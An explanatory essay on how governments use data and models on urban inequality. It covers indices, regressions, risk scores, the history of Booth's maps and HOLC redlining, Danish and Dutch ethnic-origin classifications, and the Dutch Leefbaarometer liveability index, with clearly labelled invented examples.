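# Datafication of governance: statistical and algorithmic models in policy on urban inequality

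## What datafication of governance is and which models governments use on cities

Datafication of governance means recording people, places and events as data that public institutions use to make decisions. In cities, they use the data to decide where to spend money, which streets the police patrol, which welfare claims to investigate and, in some countries, which housing estates to demolish. Sometimes the data are as simple as an unemployment rate. Often officials first run them through a model, a formula or computer program that condenses many records into a score, a forecast or a map.

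Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, trace the term to a 2013 book on big data by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who used "datafy" to mean putting something in a quantified form that people can tabulate and analyse. Mejias and Couldry reserve the term for the digital present. Burrell and Singh (2024), in *Reimagining the State in a Data-Driven World*, argue that the modern state "has always been datafied"; the word "statistics" first meant a science of the facts of a state. This broader use suits government better, because officials counted and classified people, and acted on the results, well before they had computers.

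### Digitisation, quantification and automation

Digitisation is storing records electronically. A housing office that scans its paper files has digitised them, but it cannot sort tenants by rent owed using the scanned images alone. Quantification is expressing something as a number, as when a surveyor records a flat's size as 62 square metres. The office datafies its flats when it collects such figures in a common form and uses them to allocate homes.

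Van Toorn, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Automation*, define automation as the use of technology to perform tasks without human intervention. In government, that can mean letting a system make decisions. Automation can work with very little data. For example, a pension that starts automatically on a birthday requires only one date. Datafication can also happen without automation, as when a councillor reads a table of neighbourhood scores and then debates with colleagues what to do. In practice, one tends to lead to the other. Van Toorn and colleagues note that once an agency automates one task, there is pressure to automate adjacent tasks.

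### From a record to a measure

In an invented example, Nadia and Karim rent a flat on an estate with their two children. In March Karim loses his warehouse job and registers for unemployment benefit, and a clerk opens a record. Somebody has already chosen to measure unemployment by counting registrations, so Karim's neighbour, who lost the same job but never claimed, is missing from the figures.

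The record then categorizes Karim as "unemployed, no diploma". He was born in the city but his parents were not, so the population register also gives him an ethnic category, under a rule that a statistics office wrote and could have written differently.

Next, an analyst groups people by area and must choose each area's boundaries. On the estate, 120 of the 800 adults are unemployed, or 15 percent. Across the canal, 12 of the 400 adults in a row of owner-occupied houses are unemployed. If one boundary encloses both, the unemployment rate is 132 out of 1,200, or 11 percent, even though nobody's circumstances have changed.

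The city now runs its model, an index with three indicators. Unemployment gets a weight of 0.5, the share of adults without a diploma 0.25, and the share on a low income 0.25. On the estate alone those shares are 15, 30 and 20 percent, which gives a score of 7.5 + 7.5 + 5 = 20. For the estate and the row of houses together they are 11, 22 and 14 percent, and the score is 14.5. At this step the city chooses which indicators to include and how much weight to give each.

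A committee then sets the cut-off at 18, because the budget covers about ten areas and ten areas score above 18. The estate qualifies, but it would not have qualified with a cut-off of 21 or with the other boundary.

Finally, the committee chooses a measure. It could open a job centre on the estate, stop letting empty flats there to unemployed newcomers, or clear the flats for renovation and sale. A score of 20 does not indicate which of these to choose. Suppose the committee chooses renovation. Karim found new work in October, but the index uses the previous year's figures, and his family still receives the letter asking tenants to move out.

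The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a similar process as the "government data value cycle", in which raw, isolated datasets become information and knowledge, which then become the basis for action. This is a fair description, but the family's case makes it easier to see that the clerk, the statistician, the analyst and the committee each made a decision along the way. Karvonen and Hargreaves (2023), in *Data politics in the built environment*, call decisions about what to collect and what to ignore "unavoidably political". The canal boundary is a modest example, since it determined who got the letter even if the analyst had no political aim.

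### Four kinds of model

An index, like the one above, is a weighted sum of indicators. Its makers choose the weights or borrow them from another calculation. There is no outcome to check a score of 20 against, so critics can only dispute the choice of indicators or weights.

A regression estimates from data how an outcome varies with several other quantities at once. Suppose the city asks residents of 200 areas how satisfied they are with their neighbourhood, on a scale from 1 to 10. An analyst looks for the equation whose predictions lie closest to the answers (the usual method makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible) and gets:

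satisfaction = 7.8 − 0.06 × unemployment rate − 0.04 × burglaries per 1,000 residents

For an area with 15 percent unemployment and 10 burglaries, the predicted satisfaction is 7.8 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 6.5. Among areas with the same burglary rate, predicted satisfaction is 0.06 points lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment. This alone does not show that lowering unemployment would raise satisfaction.

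An agent-based model simulates thousands of households instead of using an equation for the whole city. Each household follows a few rules, for instance about when to move, and the analyst observes the pattern that results. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a famous example. Such a simulation shows what would happen if people followed those rules, but analysts need separate evidence to establish whether they actually do.

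A risk score estimates how likely a person or place is to show some outcome, and is used to decide whom or what to check. Suppose inspectors opened 1,000 benefit files last year and found errors in 80. A program searches for features that were more common among those 80 and uses them to give each new file a score between 0 and 1. Inspectors start with the highest scores, though some of those files will be false positives, flagged although nothing is wrong with them. The scores can be compared with what happened later, but the comparison is fair only if inspectors also open some low-scoring files, because errors in unopened files go undetected. Van Toorn and colleagues describe a similar problem in policing. A model marks a neighbourhood as high-risk, more officers go there and make more arrests than average, and the arrests then seem to justify the mark. This is a feedback loop, in which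 a model's output changes the data it later learns from.

The four kinds overlap. Analysts often use a regression to set the weights of an index, and many risk scores come from regressions with a yes-or-no outcome.

### A short history

Charles Booth, a shipowner, ran an inquiry into life and labour in London from 1886 to 1903 and published maps that coloured each street by the income and social class of its residents. For the first edition, dated 1889, he relied on School Board visitors, officials who called on families about their children's schooling. Ten years later, his investigators walked the streets with policemen on their beats and recorded their own impressions and the policemen's remarks, according to LSE Library's *What were the poverty maps?*. The legend, transcribed in The National Archives' *Charles Booth's poverty map of London*, has seven classes. Light blue marks families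 on 18 to 21 shillings a week, and black marks the "Lowest class. Vicious, semi-criminal." The scale therefore combined income with judgments of character, which were based partly on policemen's opinions.

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US federal agency that bought and refinanced troubled mortgages, surveyed more than 200 cities and graded their neighbourhoods for lending risk from A (green) to D (red). According to *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023), 19 realtors helped to prepare 189 area descriptions in Cleveland, and a smaller group of local real estate and lending figures then reviewed the whole map. The criteria included the age and condition of housing and the residents' economic status and race, and the printed form included a question about "infiltration" by black or foreign families. In the nine large cities studied, over 95 percent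 of black homeowners lived in red zones, although 92 percent of the homeowners in those zones were white.

These maps illustrate the difference between correlation and cause. Two things correlate when they tend to occur together. One causes the other if changing the first would change the second. A neighbourhood that the HOLC coloured red in 1937 might have cheap houses and few homeowners decades later. The red grade may have caused this by scaring lenders away, or the neighbourhood may already have been declining and the map-makers recorded what they saw. The correlation would be the same in both cases, but a different map would have helped only if the grade itself caused the harm.

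Fishback and colleagues show that comparing the two sides of a boundary between a C zone and a D zone cannot by itself isolate the effect of the maps, because the sides already differed before the maps existed. In the 1930 census, at least five years before the first map, house prices at the boundary were 9 percent lower on the D side, and the black share of residents was 5 percentage points higher. They also estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps accounts for between 4 and 20 percent of the concentration of black households in D zones. Most black families lived deep inside areas that met the agency's criteria for high risk on other grounds, and the paper attributes those conditions to decades of discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing.

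To address this difficulty, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2019), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, combined the boundary comparison with a statistical adjustment for how likely a place was to receive such a boundary. They also compared mapped cities with cities just below the HOLC's population cutoff for mapping, which can show what happened without a map. They concluded that the maps did lasting harm by reducing access to credit. Fishback, Rose and colleagues, in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the maps had little effect on where federal programmes supported mortgages. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured home loans, had excluded black neighbourhoods by its own method before the HOLC maps existed, and the HOLC had made about 90 percent of its loans before its survey began. This is strong evidence against an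 effect through federal lending. The maps may still have affected private lending, and the comparison between cities is the best reason to think they did.

Planners had computers by the 1950s, and Boeing, Batty and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Analytics*, date the start of combined transport and land-use modelling to that decade's Chicago Area Transportation Study. Many of these models borrowed from the physics of gravity, so that the number of trips between two districts grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them. Early versions treated the city as a system in balance. In the 1960s and 1970s researchers added models of residential growth and grids whose cells change according to their neighbours. Modellers hoped to forecast cities decades ahead, but that hope faded. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that social problems are "wicked",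 too ill-defined to solve like engineering problems. Metropolitan planners still run descendants of the early models, and Boeing and colleagues warn that these can lend scientific credit to "what is nearly divination".

Urban analytics today mostly starts with data from phones, transit cards, cameras and complaint lines, and looks for patterns in them. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Researchers have estimated travel demand from the phone records of millions of people and given streets safety scores based on photographs. People who do not use the platforms are missing from the data, and Boeing and colleagues note that minority groups are often among them. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), cities now depend on a layer of systems that sense, score and simulate urban conditions, and the design of that layer limits what a city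 government can observe and therefore what it can claim to govern.

### Two criticisms and the case for data

One of the two main complaints about these models is that modellers treat categories, above all ethnic origin, as neutral data, when an institution made them by a rule. Mejias and Couldry argue that data do not exist in nature and that somebody has to abstract them from life. That alone does not discredit a category, since the unemployment rate is just as much a construction and is still useful. The complaint is convincing when another, equally defensible rule would change who gets flagged, or when officials slip into essentialism, which means treating a group label as a fixed property that explains how the group's members behave.

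The other complaint is that modelling distances the modellers from the people they model, replacing personal knowledge with numbers. Van Toorn and colleagues point to systems that flag people as suspected of welfare fraud before they can explain what happened. Consulting the public may not reduce that distance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of three American cases including a child-welfare screening tool and a police surveillance project, argues that agencies convert public participation itself into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. Its evidence is official documents, so it shows more about how agencies record participation than about what residents experienced. Some distance may also be useful. Burrell and Singh draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who saw bureaucracy as an impersonal system of rules, and interpret that impersonality as a move toward fairer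 treatment. Closer contact doesn't guarantee fairness either, since Booth's investigators walked every street and his map still used the label "vicious, semi-criminal".

The case for data is that need and discrimination are harder to see without it. Boeing and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which requests for city services from low-income communities of colour got a faster response when residents reported through an app and an algorithm assigned the work than when public managers handled it. In mortgage lending, the HOLC sent lenders thousands of survey forms that did not ask about their borrowers' race. The 1940 census did record race, and Fishback and colleagues use it to report that black households held 4.5 percent of the HOLC's mortgages, the same as their share of non-farm homeowners, but only 2.6 percent of all other lenders' mortgages. The gap does not prove discrimination, since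 black owners may have differed in income or in how often they borrowed, but nobody could have measured it without a racial category on the census form.

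## How official statistics define ethnic origin

Karim, the tenant in the invented example, got an ethnic category because his parents were born abroad. The Danish and Dutch statistics offices would both have given him one, but their rules differ, so some people count as having a foreign origin in one country but not in the other. In both countries, a computer works out the category from population registers, without anyone asking the person.

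### The Danish rule

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, takes its information from the CPR register, which covers everyone who has ever lived in the country. Its *Definition of the concepts of immigrants, descendants and persons of Danish origin* (2024) defines an immigrant as someone born abroad without a parent who is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark, and a descendant as someone born in Denmark without such a parent. Anyone with at least one such parent is of Danish origin, wherever they were born. If the register has no information about either parent, a person born abroad counts as an immigrant.

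The agency then assigns immigrants and descendants a country of origin. According to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, this is the mother's country of birth when the register names both parents. If she was born in Denmark, the agency uses the country of citizenship. If only one parent is known, it uses that parent's country of birth. If neither is known, it uses the country of birth for an immigrant and the country of citizenship for a descendant.

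Finally, the agency uses a list to classify the country as Western or non-Western. Statistics Denmark's *Definition of western countries and non-western countries* lists the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, five very small European states, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as Western. All other countries are "non-Western", including Turkey, Russia, Ukraine, Serbia and all of Africa, Asia, and South and Central America. Stateless people are also classified as non-Western.

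A "non-Western" descendant is someone born in Denmark who has no parent who is both a Danish citizen and Danish-born, and whose country of origin is not on the Western list. The category includes Danish citizens, as Atalay (2026) points out in *When Context Disappears*.

### The Dutch rule, until 2022

Statistics Netherlands (CBS) classified people by their parents' birthplace and ignored the parents' citizenship. *The Datafication of Race-Ethnicity*, a dissertation on Dutch government data (van Schie, 2022), presents the rule as a decision tree. Someone with two parents born in the Netherlands was *autochtoon*, roughly "of this soil". Someone with at least one parent born abroad was *allochtoon*, "of other soil". *Allochtonen* born abroad were assigned their own country of birth as their origin. Those born in the Netherlands were assigned their mother's country of birth, or their father's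 if their mother was also born in the Netherlands. At the end of 2016, CBS replaced the term *allochtoon* with "person with a migration background" but kept the definition.

CBS's *Person with a non-western migration background* defined "non-Western" countries as those of Africa, South America and Asia, plus Turkey, but not Indonesia or Japan. CBS exempted these two because of the "socioeconomic and cultural position" of the people who had come from them, mostly people born in the former Dutch East Indies and employees of Japanese companies with their families. CBS's *Person with a western migration background* counts Europe apart from Turkey, North America and Oceania as Western.

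Van Schie dates the split to 1989 and its formal adoption in policy to 1999. CBS began phasing it out at the start of 2022 (CBS, 2022). According to CBS's *The new classification by origin in brief*, the change was gradual because the split was built into sampling and weighting models as well as publications.

CBS's *New classification of population by origin* explains why the agency dropped the distinction between Western and non-Western. The terms did not correspond to geography. Each group was very mixed, but the opposing labels led readers to expect opposites in culture, economy and religion. People also found it odd that Japan and Indonesia were Western while South Korea and Malaysia were not. Everyone at the round tables that CBS held with ministries, universities and interest groups agreed that the distinction should be dropped. The WRR, the government's advisory council, had already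 reached the same view because the distinction "lacks scientific grounds", according to DutchNews' *CBS to stop using divisive ‘western’ and ‘non-western’ terms* (2021).

CBS now classifies people first by whether they were born in the Netherlands and then by where their parents were born. It groups countries of origin by continent but lists Turkey, Morocco, Suriname, Indonesia and the Dutch Caribbean separately. If Morocco were counted under Africa, it alone would make up almost 60 percent of residents of African origin. CBS put Russia in Europe and Turkey in Asia because most of their inhabitants live on those continents. It moved Cyprus from Asia, where the United Nations places it, to Europe because of its cultural and political ties.

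### Hard cases

The table applies the rules to six invented people. "Native" here means a citizen who was born in the country.

| Person | Denmark | Netherlands before 2022 | Netherlands from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country, both parents born in Morocco | "Non-Western" descendant | "Non-Western" | Child of migrants, Morocco |
| Born in the country, mother born in Morocco, father native | Danish origin | "Non-Western" | Child of a migrant, Morocco |
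| Born in Japan to Japanese parents | "Non-Western" immigrant | Western | Migrant, other Asia |
| Born in Ukraine to Ukrainian parents | "Non-Western" immigrant | Western | Migrant, Europe |
| Born in Brazil to two native parents | Danish origin | Dutch | Migrant, other Americas and Oceania |
| Born in the country to parents also born there, who have only Moroccan citizenship | "Non-Western" descendant | Dutch | Dutch |

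In 2015, Dutch statistics classified a migrant from Japan as Western, while Danish statistics classified the same person as "non-Western". The two countries' rules for children of mixed couples affect the totals more. Denmark counts a child as Danish if at least one parent is a Danish citizen born in Denmark, whereas the Netherlands counted a child as *allochtoon* if at least one parent was born abroad. On 1 January 2021, 1.1 million of the 2 million Dutch-born children of migrants had one parent born in the Netherlands. If those parents were also Dutch citizens, the Danish rule would have excluded more than half of the group.

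The newer Dutch rule also has odd results. CBS used to count a child born in Brazil to two Dutch-born parents as Dutch, but it now gives that child a foreign origin. CBS counts 138,000 people born abroad to two Dutch-born parents, including children of expatriates and some people whose mothers gave birth in a hospital across the border.

In the Danish statistics, a grandchild of immigrants whose parents were both born in Denmark is of Danish origin if either parent is a Danish citizen. If neither is, the child is a descendant, and so in principle are that child's children. In practice most leave the category. In 2013 Statistics Denmark classed 12,918 of 14,734 children of descendants (about 88 percent) as being of Danish origin, according to an answer to Folketinget (2014). Officials can still follow many of them through Integrationsbarometer's *Børn af efterkommere med ikke-vestlig oprindelse*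 (2017), a statistical series on "children of descendants" that covers those with at least one descendant parent and no parent of Danish origin. CBS also began to monitor a "third generation" in 2016, according to van Schie, although its rule classed these people as *autochtoon*.

An adopted child's official origin depends on which parents the register lists. If a Danish couple adopts a baby from South Korea and the register lists them as the parents, the child is classified as being of Danish origin. If the register had no parents on file, the same child would be classified as a "non-Western" immigrant. In 2018, the ministry for the economy and the interior (Økonomi- og Indenrigsministeriet) had to answer a member of parliament who asked how a government plan against "parallel societies" used these definitions and how they applied to adopted children.

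### Why Denmark divides the world this way

Statistics Denmark's *Notat om indstilling vedrørende anvendelse af landegruppering i DSTs befolkningsstatistikker* (2019), a memo on grouping countries in population statistics, explains where the agency's list came from. A government report of 1991 had proposed using the United Nations' category of "less developed countries", meaning Turkey and every country outside Europe except the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. In 2002 the agency changed the categories to Western and "non-Western" and took account of the right to immigrate. Citizens of the Nordic countries, the EU and the EEA (which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have a special position in this respect, so European countries outside that area became "non-Western". Japan was also reclassified as "non-Western".

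The right to immigrate explains why Norway and Ukraine are in different groups, but not why the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand count as Western, since their citizens have no such right. Statistics Denmark concedes that migrants from Western countries outside the EU and EEA do not resemble those from EU and EEA countries on the characteristics it examined, and that there is no analytical reason to group them together. It left them in because they make up only 6.6 percent of the Western group and barely affect its average. It does not explain why it moved Japan out of the group but kept the other four.

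The stated purpose is to describe why people immigrate, what they contribute to the economy and how they live. On this account, whether a country is Western in a geographical, political, economic or cultural sense is irrelevant. The agency reasoned that a split into two should show the largest possible difference between the groups to make analytical sense. A working group of ministries, employers, unions, municipalities and research institutes compared three alternatives between September 2018 and January 2019. Separating Europe from the rest of the world did badly because the large Turkish and Bosnian groups have lower employment, which would have brought the European average closer to that of everyone else. Separating OECD members from other countries failed for a similar reason, as Turkey is a member.

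Dividing the EU and EEA from the rest worked about as well as the existing split. The agency decided to offer the new division as a second option from 2020 and keep the old one, partly because lawmakers had already written "non-Western" into rules on housing and on sharing money between municipalities. It also thought a new name was unrealistic for that reason.

### The argument that the category is not neutral

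Critics of the category argue that statisticians could have drawn the line elsewhere, that they drew it where they did for a purpose, that models then use the label as if it were a property of the person, and that readers take the result as a fact about the group. Each of these four claims faces a serious objection, and the evidence is better for some claims than for others.

The Dutch divided countries differently, Denmark previously used another division, and the 2019 memo compares three more. According to Statistics Denmark's *Notat om ny landegruppering*, an annex to the memo, no other country uses the Danish definition. Norway groups countries in nearly the same way but calls the two categories group 1 and group 2. In *Non-Western*, written for the Danish organisation Refugees Welcome, Kristensen (2026) objects that the division is not logically coherent because Romania and Bulgaria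 count as Western while Serbia and Bosnia do not.

Statistics Denmark publishes its definitions, which answers a charge of secrecy and made it possible to check the hard cases above. A defender can also argue that any division of more than 200 countries into two groups will have awkward borders. But few people who read "non-Western" in a newspaper will look up whether it includes Japan, and the agency itself concedes that the name does not make clear the basis for the division.

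The purpose behind the line is a bigger problem, because it can build part of the finding into the category. Suppose migrants come in equal numbers from four countries, with employment rates of 75, 70, 55 and 40 percent. The countries can be sorted into two pairs in three ways, with gaps between the pairs' averages of 25, 10 or 5 points. If an analyst chooses the sorting with the largest gap and reports 25 points, part of that gap comes from the choice of sorting. The Danish agency did not search through every possible list, but it did reject Europe as a grouping because Turks and Bosnians would have narrowed the gap. It also admits some circularity. Migrants from the EU are alike because they have the same rights to live in Denmark, and those rights are reflected in their employment.

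The old Dutch rule was more openly circular. CBS counted people from Indonesia and Japan as Western because of their socioeconomic position, so any later finding that the "non-Western" group was worse off was partly a result of how CBS had classified people. When CBS designed the replacement, it avoided classifications based on income or values, in part because they might pre-empt the question a researcher wants to study.

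In *A report on the demographic composition of countries*, an expert report for a legal case, Ben Bradford (2022) compared census and survey data for the countries Denmark lists as Western. He concluded that they are ethnically similar, but neither geographically close nor economically alike. This is evidence about the result of the selection, not about what the agency intended. EU membership alone would produce much of the similarity, but it would not explain why the list includes New Zealand and excludes Japan.

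Coarse categories can be accurate enough for some purposes. A division that follows residence rights may work well for a population forecast, which depends on roughly how many people will arrive and how long they will stay. But a category's average can describe its members poorly. The Danish immigration and integration ministry's note *Landegruppering af indvandrere og efterkommere i Danmark* (2020) shows how much employment and conviction rates vary within the "non-Western" category. In 2018, 52.6 percent of "non-Western" women aged 25 to 64 had jobs, against 68.2 percent of Western women. Among "non-Western" women, the rate was 41.9 percent for those with origins in Turkey, the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and 61.6 percent for the rest. This gap of almost 20 points was larger than the gap of nearly 16 between the two official groups. Among "non-Western" men aged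 15 to 29, 3.5 percent were convicted under the criminal code that year, but the rate was 4.6 percent for those with origins in the same countries and 1.8 percent for the rest.

Once the "non-Western" label is in a dataset, a model treats it as a property of the person, like age. Unlike age, the label depends on the country doing the classifying, so a Japanese engineer would be labelled differently in Copenhagen and Rotterdam. In a simple regression, a lawyer born in Aarhus to Pakistani parents and a Syrian refugee who arrived last month both have a 1 in the "non-Western" column, and the model adds the same amount to its prediction for each. With data on individuals, an analyst can add columns for length of stay, education and country of birth so that the model can distinguish the two. This helps less when the only input is the percentage of "non-Western" residents in an area, because both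 people count equally toward it. The Leefbaarometer, the Dutch government's liveability index, used such a percentage for some years.

The Danish ministry rightly warns that the correlations in its figures do not establish causes, since differences between countries may come from education, age, sex or length of stay, for which it did not adjust. Yet Statistics Denmark reports that public debate treats the "non-Western" group as uniform, although its members at best have in common that they are not in the other group, and that the division has become normative in a way nobody foresaw in 2002. The Disorder of Things' *The Epistemic Production of “Non-Western Immigrants” in Denmark* (2020) also places the category at the centre of Danish policy and media debate on migration. Both are informed observations, but neither measures what readers believe. Law provides better evidence, because its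 effects do not depend on anyone believing in a cause. Danish housing law, for instance, attaches consequences to the share of "non-Western" residents.

### Refined methods and crude labels

In 2025, some computational scientists called this pattern "data-driven new essentialism". They describe quantitative research on segregation as two steps: sorting people into groups, then analysing how the groups are spread over the city. Methods for the analysis have moved from simple indices to simulations and machine learning, but the sorting often still relies on whatever categories the census or register supplies, because discrete labels let the model run. The sophisticated analysis then makes the labels seem more scientific than they are. For example, a hypothetical city might replace a one-line formula with a neural network that forecasts every street's population for 2040. If its inputs are "native",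 "Western" and "non-Western", it will forecast only the distribution of those three categories.

The argument rests on examples rather than an experiment. It does not compare a model's results under crude and fine labels, which would be the natural test. If a forecast hardly changes when 200 countries replace two groups, the crude label did little damage to the forecast, whatever its effect on the debate. Labels can also become more detailed, as in the Dutch system, which now distinguishes individual countries. A researcher may use a group label for convenience without believing that it explains behaviour, so a charge of essentialism needs support from the study's conclusions as well as its data categories. The notion is still a useful check on the common mistake of judging a study by its method without asking who wrote the categories.

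In his dissertation, van Schie reads Dutch census reports from 1899 onwards and finds that the terms for people's origins kept changing their meaning. In the 1947 census, *autochtoon* meant a person born in the municipality where he or she lived, and in 1960 *allochtoon* meant a person born anywhere else, even in the next town. Around 1970 the two words came to distinguish the Dutch from foreigners. The sociologist Hilda Verweij-Jonker chose the groups covered in her 1971 book *Allochtonen in Nederland* partly because people could recognise them by skin colour and language.

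After protests over privacy around the 1971 census, CBS stopped holding traditional censuses and from 1981 drew on municipal registers, so people no longer described themselves and could not dispute how CBS classified them. From 1985 immigrants could become Dutch after five years. Those who did disappeared from statistics based on nationality, so CBS turned to their parents' birthplace to keep them visible. In 2014 CBS put its tables online for the public, and it later let other people's software retrieve them directly. Anyone could then combine data on origin with data on crime or welfare, even when no policy question called for it. *Troubled Taxonomies and the Calculating State* (2016) adds that people usually don't notice such category-making, because it happens when they register for ordinary public services.

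Van Schie concludes that new names cannot repair the system. He uses Ann Laura Stoler's term "colonial aphasia" for people's loss of the words that would connect a practice to its colonial past. The tables behind the harmless-sounding term "migration background" stayed the same. Van Schie, Smit and López Coombs had argued earlier, in *Racing through the Dutch Governmental Data Assemblage* (2020), that data systems "actively produce hierarchical distinctions" between groups. They are right that statisticians produce the dividing line, but the difference in income between two families would exist without it.

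His documents are good evidence that the rule changed and that the data came to be used beyond their original purposes, but weaker evidence of motive. He suggests that the state, consciously and subconsciously, tries to keep the category "Dutch" ethnically homogeneous, and he compares the third-generation statistics to the American "one-drop" rule, under which a single black ancestor made a person black. But his own history gives a simpler reason, which is that the state wanted to see how naturalised migrants were doing. The comparison also goes too far, since the Dutch rule went back only to the parents, while the American rule had no generational limit.

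### Self-description, registers and nationality

Governments record origin in three main ways: they ask people their ethnic group, assign them an ancestry from registers, or record their nationality. The census of England and Wales has asked about ethnic group since 1991, and in 2021 people could tick one of 19 boxes or write in an answer. Denmark and the Netherlands assign ancestry from registers. A Danish working group of officials and researchers contrasts this with the United States, which divides its population by race or ethnicity. Many countries record nationality, a legal status that a person can gain or lose.

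Suppose Meryem was born in The Hague to Kurdish parents from Turkey and has a Dutch passport. In a British-style census she could write "Kurdish". The Dutch register lists her origin as Turkey because it records countries rather than ethnic groups. Van Schie notes that this can place people in the category of the state they fled. Data on nationality would not distinguish her from other Dutch citizens.

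Only self-identification can show how people see their own ethnic origin, and it still works for the grandchildren of immigrants. However, people's answers depend on the categories offered and may change over time, and they cannot show when a family arrived or from where. A population register can show both for everyone at little cost, and officials can link it to records of jobs and schooling without relying on people's willingness to answer. It cannot show identity, language, religion or whether strangers take someone for a foreigner.

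Nationality is the right measure for studying who may vote, stay or be deported, but a poor measure of origin because people who naturalise drop out of the figures. In *Racialized, but Equal?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Sarah Ganty discusses a December 2025 ruling on the Danish housing law. She explains that the EU's Court of Justice does not accept nationality or birthplace alone as a sign of ethnic origin, but accepts that a category combining them can be one. She objects that either alone can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

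A woman born in The Hague to two Dutch-born parents is Dutch in the population register and by passport, but an employer who rejects applicants with Turkish or Kurdish surnames would still reject her if she had one. To measure this discrimination, a government would have to ask people how they describe their own ethnicity, and some governments, notably France's, restrict that question.

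## Scoring neighbourhoods: liveability and deprivation indices

The Leefbaarometer ("liveability gauge") scores every inhabited part of the Netherlands on how pleasant it is to live there, and it used to count "non-Western" residents as part of the score. Two research organisations, RIGO and Atlas voor gemeenten, built the first version for the housing ministry in 2007 and 2008, with about 50 indicators. The second version, introduced with the 2014 measurement, had 100 indicators, seven of which counted residents by origin. The third came out in December 2021 and has 94 indicators, none of them about origin. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister voor Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), the interior minister calls the index an instrument for monitoring and signalling. Municipalities have also used it to argue that they need the power to refuse homes to certain newcomers.

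### How the Leefbaarometer scores a street

The makers define liveability as the degree to which an environment meets the demands and wishes people have of it. Surveying residents every two years in enough detail to compare streets would cost too much. The makers therefore use places where they have residents' opinions to work out which features of the surroundings are associated with good or bad opinions, then use those features to predict liveability in the rest of the country.

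The Dutch Leefbaarometer calculates liveability scores for about 460,000 six-character postcodes. Each covers part of a street, with around 20 addresses and 40 residents. The public map converts these scores to squares of 100 by 100 metres. In the third version, however, most indicators are averages over a radius of 300 or 500 metres, or include data from up to about a kilometre away, with more distant data given less weight. Adjacent squares share most of their inputs, so the map is less detailed than it looks.

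The weights come from two regressions. In *Leefbaarometer 2.0*, the technical report on the second version, Leidelmeijer, Marlet and colleagues explain that the first regression predicts residents' opinions recorded in a 2012 national housing survey. The opinion measure combines residents' satisfaction with their surroundings, whether they find it unpleasant to live in the neighbourhood, and whether they feel at home there. The team dropped the 1 percent of respondents who contradicted themselves, adjusted for age because older people tend to give more satisfied answers about almost anything, and then averaged the answers of everyone within 200 metres.

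None of the three survey items mentions neighbours' origin, although some critics of the index have written that residents were asked about Turkish or Moroccan neighbours. Ethnic origin was taken from registers and used as a possible predictor of residents' ratings. If residents rated streets poorly because of traffic, and those streets also had more residents of Moroccan origin, a regression without a good measure of traffic could attribute the low ratings to the Moroccan share. The method also had a problem of its own, since respondents had no way of knowing that their answers would be used to put a weight on their neighbours' origin.

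The second regression predicts house prices, since the price difference between two otherwise identical houses should reflect how much buyers value their surroundings. The team used 82,894 observations and compared places only with others in the same municipality, so that large regional price gaps, such as that between Amsterdam and a village in Groningen, would not dominate the results. The shares of residents on welfare and disability benefits were associated with lower prices when the team compared places across the whole country, but neither share had a significant effect within municipalities.

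Leidelmeijer and colleagues tested about 400 candidate indicators and found that 100 were significant in at least one of the regressions. The regression on opinions explained 55 percent of the variation between places, which is respectable for this kind of model. The third version uses more data, from 67,000 survey respondents in 2018 and about 714,000 house sales between 2017 and 2019.

Both regressions have the same form:

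score = constant + (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + …

One of them predicts a number between 1 and 5 and the other a price in euros, so the team cannot simply add them. It subtracts the national average from each prediction and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the predictions vary. It then takes the average of the two results and converts it back to the scale of the opinion survey. The final weight of an indicator is therefore

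½ × (weight in the opinion regression + weight in the price regression × ratio of the two standard deviations)

An indicator that matters only for house prices still enters the index, at half strength.

### How a score can rise when only the residents change

Suppose an index has three indicators, with invented weights:

score = 4.30 − 0.020 × burglaries per 1,000 residents − 0.006 × "non-Western" share in percent + 0.010 × green space in percent

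An estate has 10 burglaries per 1,000 residents, a "non-Western" share of 50 percent and 20 percent green space. Its score is 4.30 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 4.00. The city then renovates some flats and sells them, and by the next measurement the "non-Western" share has fallen to 30 percent. Burglaries and green space are unchanged, so the score is now 4.30 − 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.20 = 4.12.

To raise the score as much by fighting crime, the city would have had to cut burglaries from 10 to 4 per 1,000. If the families who left all moved to a district of the same size, raising its "non-Western" share from 10 to 30 percent, that district's score would fall by 0.12. The city could report that the estate had improved, although the city's average score would be unchanged.

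The real index had smaller weights and far more indicators, so no single group's share could move a score this easily. The composition of the population still mattered a great deal in some places. Leidelmeijer and colleagues break down the 2012 score of Transvaal, a district of The Hague, which was 0.62 below the national average of 4.15. The indicators about residents lowered the score most, by 0.45, followed by those about safety, which cover crime and nuisance, at 0.34. The physical environment lowered it by another 0.15, while shops and other amenities added 0.22 and the housing stock 0.10. The resident indicators also included single-parent families, benefits and how often people moved, so the report's figures do not show how much of the 0.45 came from residents' origin.

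### The ethnic indicators in version 2.0

Seven of the 16 population indicators were the shares of "non-Western" residents, Western residents of foreign origin, Central and Eastern Europeans, Moroccans, Turks, Surinamese, and other "non-Western" residents.

Before any statistical tests, the team screened each candidate indicator on five criteria. One was that the indicator be explainable, meaning that it should plausibly affect liveability and should not give policymakers perverse incentives or undermine support for the index. The "non-Western" share and several indicators of income and benefits failed this criterion but still went through to the statistical tests. According to the report, the project's steering committee did not want the criterion to exclude indicators in advance.

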